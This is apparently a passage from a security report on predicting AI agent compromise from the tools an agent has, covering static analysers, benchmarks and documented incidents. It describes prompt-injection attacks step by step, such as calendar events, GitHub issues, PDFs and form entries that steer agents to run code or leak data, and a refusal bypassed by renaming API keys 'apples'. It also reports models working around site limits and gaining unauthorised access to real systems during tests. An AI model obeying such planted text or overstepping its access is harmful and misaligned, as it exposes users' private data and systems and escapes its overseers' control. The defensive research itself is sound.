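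In one confirmed chain, an agent using a popular browser server opens the attacker's page, clicks its button for choosing a file, and uploads a file from the user's computer. The vendor first replied that the problem was outside the project's security scope, then fixed the handling of uploads about two weeks later.

SCAN-MCP assumes an attacker who can call the server's tools through ordinary prompts or requests. This attacker is stronger than a stranger who can only plant text. A confirmed chain therefore proves that the tools permit the attack, but the stranger would still have to get a model to make the same calls in the same order.

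The program also misses flaws. With its filters off, it produced 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and the researchers confirmed 168 of them, including all 124 from the normal run. The filters therefore removed at least 44 real findings, but they also led to far fewer false alarms.

For an inventory, SCAN-MCP's most important limit is that it searches for chains only within a single server. If the example assistant's calendar reader and shell came from two servers, SCAN-MCP would analyse each server separately and miss any chain that uses both tools.

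### Three other analysers

KnotScryer looks for insecure combinations across publishers, but it examines skills instead of MCP tools. A skill is a package of written instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when it needs them. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with 13,598 skills that had passed the security review of ClawHub, a public marketplace. KnotScryer summarises what each skill takes in, produces and affects. It links two skills only if the second can use the kind of data the first produces, the agent can see that data and supply it to the second skill, and the skills' files contain evidence for this. It then searches for chains that break a security rule, such as a ban on sending private data out.

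The search found 612 chains. The researchers attacked each one in nine combinations of agent software and model, with up to two attempts per combination, and 79.2% of these attacks succeeded on average. In one demonstration, an agent had one skill for reading Outlook mail and another for sending email. The user asked it to check the mail and handle whatever needed doing. A phishing message in the inbox named the sending skill and asked for the audit-related emails, and the agent sent the attacker the contract amounts.

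A Cisco scanner that checks skills one at a time had rated every skill in 84 of the 612 chains as safe. It had flagged at least one skill in most of the others, so single-skill scanning gives some warning, but it doesn't identify the dangerous combination. The 79.2% doesn't measure how many dangerous chains KnotScryer missed.

AgentSecGraph addresses the opposite problem, code that looks dangerous but isn't. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) describes three tools that each run a system command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command; in the second, the program replaces that input with a fixed value; and in the third, the input reaches the command only after a check against a list of allowed values. A scanner that searches for commands would treat all three alike. AgentSecGraph traces backward from each sensitive operation to determine whether the agent's input can reach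 it, and records any safeguards along the way.

It found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 code repositories, and evidence of a path from an input to 41% of them. It leaves the final judgment to a person. Cui tested 22 operations by hand. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards protected the other 20. Labelling every tool that contains a risky operation as dangerous would therefore produce many false alarms, although Cui did not choose the 22 to be representative.

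*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) is the quickest to use and scans 22,000 lines in under a second. It checks both Python code and the configuration files that connect an agent to its MCP servers. Those files matter for an inventory because they can reveal overly broad disk access, exposed passwords and servers from unverified sources, none of which appears in a tool's code. It follows data only within a single function, so it would probably miss the route from `get_news` to `sync_prefs`.

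| Program | What it examines | How it connects tools | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACaM | Python source code of a whole agent | Follows data through shared channels | 98.3% macro-F1 on 24 agents |
| SCAN-MCP | Source code of one MCP server, in several languages | Asks a model about each pair, then searches for chains | 124 of 150 sampled reports confirmed |
| KnotScryer | Instructions and scripts of many skills | Links outputs the agent can see to inputs it can supply | 79.2% of attacks on the reported chains succeeded |
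| AgentSecGraph | Source code in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript | Doesn't; traces each risky operation back to its inputs | Kept 91.1% of the relevant context in nine test cases |
| Agent Audit | Python code and configuration files | Doesn't; checks functions and settings | Found 40 of 42 known flaws, with 6 false alarms |

The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the programs. An owner with the source code of a whole Python agent would learn most from ACaM. For someone who installs ready-made connectors, Agent Audit's check of the configuration files is an easy first step.

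### What code analysis cannot see

All these methods need the code, which the owner doesn't have for many connectors. If a connector runs on its publisher's computers, the owner has to rely on the description. Even when the code is available, the analysis can't follow a request into someone else's service. ACaM can trace the news token to the preferences service but can't show whether that service stores it, logs it or passes it on. Requests may also go to a second AI service, and PromptArmor has counted the Claude connectors that appear to send them there.

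*Exposed by Design* (2026) instead tests the behaviour of live MCP servers on the public internet, which can catch problems in a server whose code is closed. But a test shows only how the server responds to that test, so it is much easier to prove that a server has an ability than that it lacks one.

Obfuscated code, which is deliberately written to be hard to follow, is also difficult to analyze. Santra and colleagues assume an attacker who hides an ability behind an innocent description, not one who writes code to defeat the analysis. ACaM marks what it can't resolve as UNKNOWN, so the owner learns where the gaps are. SCAN-MCP excluded 9,654 tools, or 10.7%, because it could not match them to their code, and it may also miss tools that generate code while running. If SCAN-MCP reports nothing about a tool, the tool may be safe, or SCAN-MCP may never have examined it.

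A code analysis applies only to the version examined. A publisher can change a remote connector at any time without the agent's owner installing anything. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, finds that the registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions that agents rely on, so an owner can't use it to confirm that today's tool is the one that passed the analysis.

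## Incidents in which an added connector made a new attack possible

An owner can check these methods against published incidents by asking which tools the agent already had, which tool or connection made the attack possible, and whether the labels would have revealed the danger beforehand. Most of these incidents are demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own accounts or a copy of a system. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so an owner can use the incidents to find gaps in the methods, but not to estimate how often the methods' warnings come true.

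### A calendar event that ran code

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers, accepts extensions that install with one click. Each is a packaged MCP server. Unlike Chrome extensions, which run inside the browser's sandbox, these run with the user's full privileges and can read files, run system commands and use stored passwords. In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described what happened when a researcher used one of them, Desktop Commander, alongside a Google Calendar connector.

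Desktop Commander runs commands on the user's computer. A stranger has no easy way to reach it without the calendar, because the model mostly reads what the user types. The calendar lets a stranger's event steer the model, but the event can't make the model run anything unless Desktop Commander is also connected. With both connected, a stranger can get code execution under rules 1 and 4 of the worked closure.

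The researcher created a calendar event named "Task Management". Its text told Claude, in undisguised plain English, to download a code repository to a folder on the computer and run its make file, a list of commands for building a program. Whoever controls the repository chooses those commands. The researcher then asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it for me". Claude downloaded the repository and ran the make file, and according to LayerX, no confirmation prompt appeared.

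LayerX counts 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, assigned the score himself.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw and told LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic describes these connectors as local development tools that run in the user's own environment. Users choose which MCP servers to install and grant them permissions, which determine what the servers can reach. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the user to have deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advises the same caution as with any third-party software.

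Anthropic is right that permission prompts matter. A user who still had to approve each command could have noticed that a calendar request had led to a download. But a user could grant permission to read a calendar and permission to run commands separately, without realising that together they let a stranger's invitation trigger commands. LayerX sells browser security, and its advice to avoid MCP connectors wherever security matters goes well beyond what one test can support. A narrower remedy would be to keep the two tools out of the same session.

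An analyst could have predicted this entire attack from the tool list alone, because calendar events are an untrusted source and Desktop Commander is an unrestricted shell.

### Strangers who write to a developer's work queue

#### GitHub

In the GitHub exploit of May 2025, a single added connector, GitHub's MCP server, supplied all three properties of the lethal trifecta. Before the user added it, Claude Desktop had no access to the user's code.

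For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with a public Pacman game and several private repositories. The planted issue contained no obvious threat. Willison quotes it in his own *GitHub MCP Exploited* as a complaint that the project's author deserved more recognition, with a request to go through all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues, it published the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

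Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own commercial product can enforce.

GitHub (2025) responded to the wider problem that August by scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and other credentials. The scan would stop an agent from pasting an access token into a public page, but it would probably have missed the demonstrated leak, because a salary isn't a credential. GitHub's lockdown mode comes closer to preventing that leak, because it withholds issues written by people who don't have permission to change the code. Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub alone could not solve the problem on its server, but lockdown mode suggests that the server can at least close this route. Planted text can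 still arrive through another connector.

Correctly labelling the GitHub connector would have given its owner the warning before they used it, though an owner who thought of it as a single tool for managing code might have missed the warning.

#### Cursor with Jira

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can read the developer's files and make web requests. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* tested it in 2025 with an added connector for Jira, a service that tracks work as tickets. Many companies automatically copy customers' requests into Jira from a help-desk service, so an outsider can get text to the agent by emailing the support address.

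Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes a planted Jira ticket that asked Cursor for API keys. Cursor refused, so the researcher replaced "API keys" with "apples", defined in the ticket as long strings starting with "eyj", as many login tokens do. Cursor then found a token in the project. It could deliver the token either in a comment on the ticket, which some companies copy back to the help desk, or inside a web address on the attacker's site.

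A second attack targeted dummy Amazon cloud credentials that the researcher had stored outside the project. Cursor refused several attempts but complied with a ticket that contained encoded instructions and used the word "waffles" for the credentials, even though a setting that should protect such files was on. Cursor prepared the web request that would have sent the credentials but did not complete it, because the researcher had turned off automatic approval as a precaution.

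Cursor's team replied to Zenity Labs within three days that this was "a known issue". It advised users to review each MCP server, connect only those with trusted content, and list sensitive files in `.cursorignore`. Zenity Labs also recommends using this file, but only as a best-effort measure.

Snyk's scanner would not have predicted the leak, because it examined only the connectors a user had added, and the file reader and web requests came with Cursor. Snyk Labs has since added an option that includes built-in tools, and with it the scanner flags the flow. To predict the leak, a tool list would also have had to show that customers could write tickets. That depends on how a company has connected its help desk and can't be read from Jira's tool descriptions.

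#### Fake error reports

An attack from June 2026 reached real companies through the connector for Sentry, a service that collects software crash reports. The connector lets a coding agent read these reports. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes a fake report whose "Resolution" section contained a command and looked exactly like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked the agent to fix unresolved issues, it ran the command. Tenet, the firm that did the research, reported an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

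According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. This was a demonstration, but it took place on working systems instead of a prepared account. Sentry responded with a filter for the specific text in Tenet's test, so an attacker could avoid it by using different words. Tenet thinks a general fix is difficult because the agents treat a tool's output as instructions.

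This attack was also predictable from the labels, because the agents could already run commands and the connector brought in reports that an outsider could write. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a related attack through Microsoft's service for software teams, in which the agent uses the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

### Search and weather tools that sent data out

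Notion is a workspace for notes, documents and databases. Its version 3.0, released in September 2025, introduced agents that could search both the workspace and the web. Willison writes in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* that the first published attack appeared within a day of the release.

For the attack, CodeIntegrity prepared a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and hid instructions in it as white text on a white background. The instructions, which Schneier quotes in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, told Notion's AI agent to read a list of clients, join the companies' names and yearly revenues into one string, and add the string to a web address. They then told the agent to enter the whole address as a web search, which sent the data to the attacker. A user only had to upload the file and ask for a summary. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

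A Notion agent without web search could still have read the PDF and the client list, but the search tool gave it a way to send the list to an outsider. As in the deep research case, this ability is easy to miss because the tool is called "search". An owner who asked where the text of a query is sent would have found it.

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports Notion's response, which came a day after The Decoder's first article on the attack. Notion improved its detection of planted instructions, including those in attached files. Users now have to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it, and administrators can turn off web access. Turning off web access removes the route CodeIntegrity used to send data out, whereas detection has to recognise each new wording of the planted instructions.

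In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) started with Claude Desktop and a connector for Monzo, a British bank, which could read the balance of one author's real account. They then added a second connector, a hostile weather server. Its code was a beginner's example from the official MCP documentation with fewer than 25 extra lines.

Those lines added a tool named `send_research_data`, which posted whatever it received to a free public website for inspecting web traffic. They also added a ready-made prompt for personalised weather advice. According to the prompt, a bank balance would help the assistant decide whether to suggest a taxi or public transport, and sending the data on would improve the service.

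When the user chose the forecast prompt, Claude found the bank's tool, read the balance and sent it out with the user's location and the time. The balance, £1,469.36, appeared on the attackers' page. The set-up took under two hours and cost nothing.

Claude Desktop asked for permission before every call, including the one that sent the balance. Croce and South assumed that a typical user would agree, but the experiment didn't test this because the only user was one of them. They also mention two practical limits: Monzo's login expires after 30 hours, and a user might wonder why a weather service needs to send data anywhere. They did not report a vendor's response, and their advice is for users and the protocol's designers.

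An owner could have recognized the risk from the server's tool list, despite its misleading name. A tool that posts arbitrary data to an outside address is a sink whatever its purpose, and the server's publisher wrote the text that steered the model. With a bank connector already in place, the result was predictable. A more careful attacker could have hidden the posting inside the forecast tool, where only code analysis would have found it.

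### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a separate AI agent to sort the project's GitHub issues. *Clinejection* (2026), by security researcher Adnan Khan, describes what went wrong.

Before the agent was added, opening an issue only created text for the maintainers to read. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. It had an unrestricted shell, tools for reading, writing and editing files, and web access. The issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt, so from the first day strangers' text was in the same session as the shell.

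Khan found that an attacker could go from there to Cline's published software in four steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package. The agent does so, and the package's installation script runs the attacker's code before the model can inspect it.
2. The code fills a storage area that the project's automated jobs share, called a cache, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes the oldest entries to make room.
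3. The code saves poisoned files under the names of the deleted ones.
4. At about two in the morning, the job that publishes a nightly test version loads the poisoned files. The attacker's code can now read the tokens that the job uses to publish.

The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. The separate tokens for the nightly version could also publish the regular version, although separating them had seemed to add protection.

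Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and the agent ran the code in every attempt. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a useful answer, and published it on 9 February. That day Cline removed the agent, stopped the publishing jobs from using the cache and replaced its tokens. It deleted the wrong npm token, however, and the exposed one stayed valid. (npm is a public registry from which developers install software.)

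On 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), records only one change, which was that installing the program also installed the personal agent OpenClaw without asking. The version stayed up for about eight hours. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads.

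The harm was real but mild, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. A researcher at Endor Labs considers the overall impact low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone with the same token could have published malware instead.

The thief very likely, but not certainly, entered through the agent. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of cache poisoning, and calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious entry point. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan announced it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats entry through the agent as established, while the AI Incident Database says only that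 the actor "reportedly" exploited the injection.

The tool list was enough to predict the attacker's first success, running code in the job, but not the release. The cache was not listed in the agent's inventory as a tool or an account. It worked like an agent's memory, which one session can write to and another program later relies on. An owner can catch such cases by checking what else reads the places a shell can write to.

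### Harm without an attacker

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to the US government. The episode prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026).

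Without live web access, the same mistakes would have affected only the test. Nobody had to plant instructions, so checking for the lethal trifecta would not reveal the risk of this kind of harm. Asking the third labelling question would, because a browser that can submit forms can change things outside the conversation. The tool list therefore shows that an agent could cause this kind of harm, but not whether it will.

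Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. This remedy works even if no one can explain or correct the model's behaviour, because the model can no longer reach the live internet during those evaluations.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports an earlier disclosure that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An inventory based on the test plan would have omitted this connection, and any closure computed from that inventory would have been too small. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment would have revealed the connection.

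### Entrances and exits missing from the list

#### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome offers shortcuts for nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail or checking Google Calendar, which a user starts with a click. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a program, but Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome never checked the mark. The Next Web reports that another extension could forge the click with six lines of code.

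The attack relies on a second extension that the user installs in the browser, while the agent's own tools stay the same. TechRadar says that any extension could carry out the attack, but The Hacker News (2026) says that the extension must already be able to run a script on Claude's website.

The forged click starts a task, but in the default mode the user still has to click an approval box before it runs. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs at once, so Manifold Security raised its severity score from 7.7 to 9.6 for users who had turned that mode on.

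Anthropic had already fixed part of the problem after an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, by stopping outside callers from sending arbitrary prompts and limiting them to the fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) summarises the researchers' objection that the patch "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". Manifold Security reported the remaining flaw in May and confirmed on 7 July that it could still be exploited in the then-current version.

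The inventory would have shown that the agent could read the user's mail and documents, but not that another program could imitate the user. The labelling questions cover who can write the content a tool returns, and are based on the assumption that requests come from the user. An owner would also have to list the programs that can imitate the user, which for a browser assistant means the other extensions.

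#### DNS lookups in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and Agentforce is its system for building agents that work with them. Many companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, a public form whose entries go straight into those records. In September 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack through this form under the name SalesBleed, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

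The attacker fills in the form and includes instructions. When an agent later processes the entry, it follows the instructions to look up other customers' company names and deal sizes and send them out. The attacker needs no Salesforce account, and no employee has to click anything.

After a similar leak a year earlier, ForcedLeak, Salesforce told customers to enforce Trusted URLs, a list of approved web addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). SalesBleed got past this control by hiding the data in domain name system (DNS) lookups, the same channel that had been open in ChatGPT's code runner. If a computer looks up a name such as `acme-50000.attacker.example`, whoever runs the name server for `attacker.example` can read the data at the start of the name, even if no page loads.

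Zenity Labs reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August. The published attack is a demonstration. 三村 (2026) adds in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the researchers could also make an agent post phishing messages in Slack. A list of connectors would have shown Slack as a sink.

For the data leak, the list would have correctly identified two properties and left the third uncertain. Entries from a public form are untrusted, and the tool for querying records reaches private data. But that tool only reads, and the data left through the display of links and images, a route that Trusted URLs seemed to block. An owner who relied on that control would have concluded that data couldn't leave, while a more cautious owner would have kept the display in the inventory as a sink until someone had tested DNS as well as ordinary links.

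Closing one route for data theft did not keep Microsoft 365 Copilot safe for long either. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reports three new ways to steal data from it by email without the user clicking anything, about a year after a similar flaw called EchoLeak.

### The cases before and after

| Case and type of evidence | Tools before | What was added | What became possible | Vendor's response | Would the list have predicted it? |
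|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025; demonstration | Chat assistant | GitHub connector | A public issue leaks private repositories | Credential scanning, lockdown mode | Yes, from one connector |
| Weather and bank, 2025; demonstration | Bank connector | Hostile weather server | The server's publisher learns the balance | None reported | Yes, if the owner reads the tools and not just the server's name |
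| Cursor with Jira, August 2025; demonstration | File reader, web requests | Jira connector | A support email leaks login tokens | Called it a known issue and advised caution | Yes, if the list includes built-in tools and who can write tickets |
| Notion 3.0, September 2025; demonstration | Workspace and uploaded files | Web search | A PDF leaks a client list | Better detection, link approval, a switch for web access | Yes, if search counts as a sink |
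| Cline, December 2025 to February 2026; real harm | Issue page read by people | Agent with a shell | An issue title leads to an unauthorised release | Removed the agent, but first revoked the wrong token | Code execution yes, the release no |
| Claude Desktop, February 2026; demonstration | Command runner | Calendar connector | A calendar event runs code | Declined to fix | Yes |
| Sentry, June 2026; demonstration on real companies' systems | Coding agent with a terminal | Sentry connector | A fake error report runs code | Filtered the test's exact text | Yes |
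| Claude for Chrome, July 2026; demonstration | Browser assistant with the user's accounts | A second browser extension | A forged click starts a task | Earlier partial fix; still open on 7 July | No, the way in isn't a tool |
| Anthropic's security tests, July 2026; real harm, no attacker | Tools in a supposedly closed environment | Internet connection left on by mistake | Models break into real systems | Disclosed the cases | No, the list itself was wrong |
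| Agentforce, September 2026; demonstration | Agent that queries customer records | Entries from a public web form | A form entry leaks other customers' data through DNS | Fixed the bypass | Partly, because a control seemed to close the exit |
| Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, October 2026; real harm, no attacker | Model without live web access | Live web access | Unintended actions on real websites | Suspended live access in internal evaluations | The ability yes, the behaviour no |

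## How well the list of tools predicts real compromises

A tool list gives an upper bound on what an attacker can do. Let H be the forbidden outcomes that an attacker could actually bring about through an agent's tools. If the labels are complete and the rules leave nothing out, then

H ⊆ cl(A) ∩ F,

where cl(A) is again the closure of the inventory's abilities and F the set of forbidden outcomes. An outcome outside the closure can't happen through the tools, however cleverly the attacker writes. An outcome inside it may never happen, because the model may refuse, lose the thread or never read the planted text.

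The first half of this argument fails when labels are wrong or missing, because the closure is then too small. Most of the incidents that the list missed involved this kind of error, with an entrance, an exit or a connection left out of the inventory. The second half depends on the model's behaviour, which no tool list records. To judge how far to trust the list, an owner therefore needs to know how accurate the labels are and how often models do what the labels allow.

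### SkillReact: pairs of skills that pass alone

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace that KnotScryer also searched. Their program, SkillReact, looks for eight abilities in each skill:

- reading files
- writing files
- sending data over the network
- accepting network connections
- reading environment settings
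- starting programs
- using credentials
- reading system information

It assigns them by searching the skill's code and instructions for text such as the command `curl` or the phrase "call an API". Ten forbidden patterns serve as the rules. For example, the pattern for data theft combines reading files with sending data, and the pattern for a "dropper", which downloads a program and runs it, combines network access, writing files and starting programs.

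Individually, 869 of the skills matched a forbidden pattern. The other 651 did not, and they form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%) because the two skills together matched a pattern. Most of the flagged pairs (71.6%) combined a skill that reads files with one that uses the network, which is unsurprising because both abilities are common.

None of the ten patterns requires an untrusted source. Wang and colleagues treat planted text as a way of delivering an attack, not as an ability, so their version of the lethal trifecta covers only access to private data and a way to send it out. An outsider may therefore have no way to reach a flagged pair.

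#### Two percentages with different denominators

Searching for words produces crude labels. For example, a skill whose instructions mention "no API keys needed" can be labelled as using credentials. To find out how many flags were sound, Wang and colleagues drew 20 examples of each pattern, 200 in all. Two language models judged each example, and then a human reviewer, who could see both verdicts, decided whether the abilities were real and the risk plausible. The reviewer upheld 39 examples. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurs, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of flags were sound, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

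The 18.2% applies to hits, not to the pairs counted in the 22.25%. A hit is one pair matching one pattern, so a pair can produce several hits. For example, if one skill reads files and uses credentials and the other sends data, the pair matches the patterns for data theft, credential theft and the trifecta, which makes three hits. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits, of which about 14,400 would be sound at the audited rate.

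The same estimate allows at most about 14,400 sound pairs, or 6.78% of the total, because each sound pair has at least one sound hit. Multiplying 22.25% by 18.2% gives 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs, but this assumes that a pair's hits are all right or all wrong and that dangerous pairs have no more hits than the rest. If real risks cluster in pairs with several hits, the share is below 4.05%.

The audit is small, so one verdict can noticeably change the overall figure. File reading with network access accounts for 43% of all hits, and the human auditor upheld 2 of its 20 examples. Upholding one more would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points. The auditor also agreed with the two language models in all 159 cases where they agreed with each other. The models may have been right, or their verdicts may have influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues say a blind second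 audit is needed to tell which.

The audit sampled only flagged pairs, which is a more serious gap for the upper-bound argument. Nobody checked a sample of the 164,500 pairs that passed, so the audit measures false alarms but not how often SkillReact clears a dangerous pair, the error that would hurt an owner who relied on it.

#### From full compliance to refusal

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on such combinations. They ran three Claude models in Claude Code with a shell and a file reader, and turned off all permission prompts. They counted each trial in which the model issued a command toward the forbidden goal, even if the command would have failed.

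In the first 81 trials, the models saw abstract descriptions of two abilities, followed by a direct request, an indirect request or a planted instruction. Seventeen trials produced a forbidden command, but none of those were among the 27 with planted instructions. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because an injection that works 10% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing 27 times in a row, and a real attacker would reword a failed attempt.

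Later trials used the text of real skills and explicitly asked the model to download a script and run it. Each model had nine trials with the same three pairs of skills. Haiku 4.5 issued the full command every time, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Opus 4.7 issued the download in eight trials but never the command to run the script. Results also varied widely among six models from other companies, which could only answer in text. Three agreed in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-max agreed fully in one. A model's caution was not consistent between experiments. In the earlier abstract trials, Sonnet 4.6 had issued more forbidden commands than Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.7.

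#### What the control shows

Wang and colleagues ran a control to test whether the dangerous pair of skills caused any of this. They kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the skills in the prompt. Each of the six non-Claude models answered three times per condition.

| Skills in the prompt | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
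| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills at all, and the dangerous pair of skills made no visible difference compared with an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explicit request and the model's disposition mattered more than the combination of skills. That is right for this experiment, but the control doesn't support the broader conclusion that inventories don't matter.

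For one thing, the request came openly from the user, whereas an inventory is supposed to show whether a stranger's text can reach a dangerous tool. More importantly, the control changed what the models read but not their tools. They had no tools in any condition, so "complied" means only that a model wrote out a command or agreed to run it. In the Claude trials, every model had a shell, which can already download, save and start a program, so adding the text of a notes skill gave it no new ability. In both cases the set A stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of changing it.

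A proper test would remove a tool while keeping the model and the planted text fixed. SCAN-MCP's control came closer to this by trying the last call without the earlier ones, and that call failed in all 19 confirmed chains.

### The same skills apart and together

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, did vary what the agent could use. They write the risk of a path through several skills as

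r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path, and q is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. A tool list can show that a path doesn't exist, which makes r zero. It can't supply a or q for a path that does exist.

The first benchmark has 150 cases, each with two skills in a simulated environment. One skill only finds things, such as files or devices, and the other changes something, such as access rights or a schedule. A trial counts as a successful attack only if the first skill finds a target, the second acts on that same target, and the change is visible in the environment. Nine models each tried every case five times in each of five conditions.

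| Condition | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% |
| Finding skill only | 0% | 0% |
| Acting skill only | 1.4% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Both, with an ordinary task | 33.6% | 0–91.5% |
| Both, with instructions to use them in sequence | 35.9% | 0.7–92.5% |

The near-zero rows are largely a product of the definition, because an agent without the acting skill can't change anything, but they still illustrate the upper bound well. The choice of model makes little difference unless the agent has both skills. When it had both, Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful sequence on an ordinary task, while DeepSeek-V4 completed it 91.5% of the time. Telling the models to use both skills barely raised the average, so most of the models that would complete the sequence did so without being told to.

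#### A skill that adds no dangerous ability

In the second benchmark, the agent decides whether to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. Without any endorsement, five models installed it in 1.1% of trials on average. When another skill, presented as a security reviewer, had first assessed it favourably, the average was 83.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 then installed it in 25.2% of trials, and the other four models each did so in at least 96.5%.

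A closure would have shown the risk here in both conditions, because the agent can install skills. It would not have shown that adding the reviewer skill made the bad outcome about 76 times as frequent, because that skill only produces text and so leaves the closure unchanged. This gap is particularly awkward because owners usually install security reviewers to reduce risk.

#### Advice mistaken for permission

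The third benchmark tests whether models treat advice as authorisation. Ten models decided whether to approve 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, personnel and privacy. They approved 15.7% when given unrelated background text, 27.0% when given an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% after a skill had given a favourable assessment without formally authorising anything.

More than half of the increase came from giving the model relevant background in the middle condition, which doesn't combine skills, although Xie and colleagues present the whole increase as a risk of combining them. In 52 of the cases, they also tested a skill that reported plain findings, and the models approved 18.4% of requests, well below the 35.1% they approved with the task description alone. Combining skills therefore explains less here than in the other two benchmarks, and the wording of a skill's output,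 which wouldn't appear in a list of tools, explains more.

All three benchmarks use simulated files, services and approvals. Their results are good evidence that models differ in how readily they complete a path, but they can't measure how often such paths lead to harm in ordinary use.

### Injection rates by type of tool

The upper bound assumes that a model obeys any planted text it reads. Developers have begun to publish how often that happens, usually in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic separates its results by type of tool. The most detailed figures from 2026 are these:

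| Type of tool | Model | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.8, May | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5, July | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.8, May | 2.09%, with 200 attempts per scenario |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5, June | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6, February | 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, 57.1% by the 200th with them |
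| Connectors | GPT-5.5, April | About 3.7% of known attacks |

"Computer use" means that the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface, as a person would. The safeguards are additional checks around the model. VentureBeat reports that they cut the rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent by a factor of about 60.

The coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Fable 5's 319-page card. Opus 4.6 did even better in an earlier coding test, with no successes in 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. The computer-use figures, from the same article, are the oldest in the table. They probably overstate the current rate, because Anthropic reports that Opus 5 made large gains over Opus 4.8 in computer use, coding and browsing.

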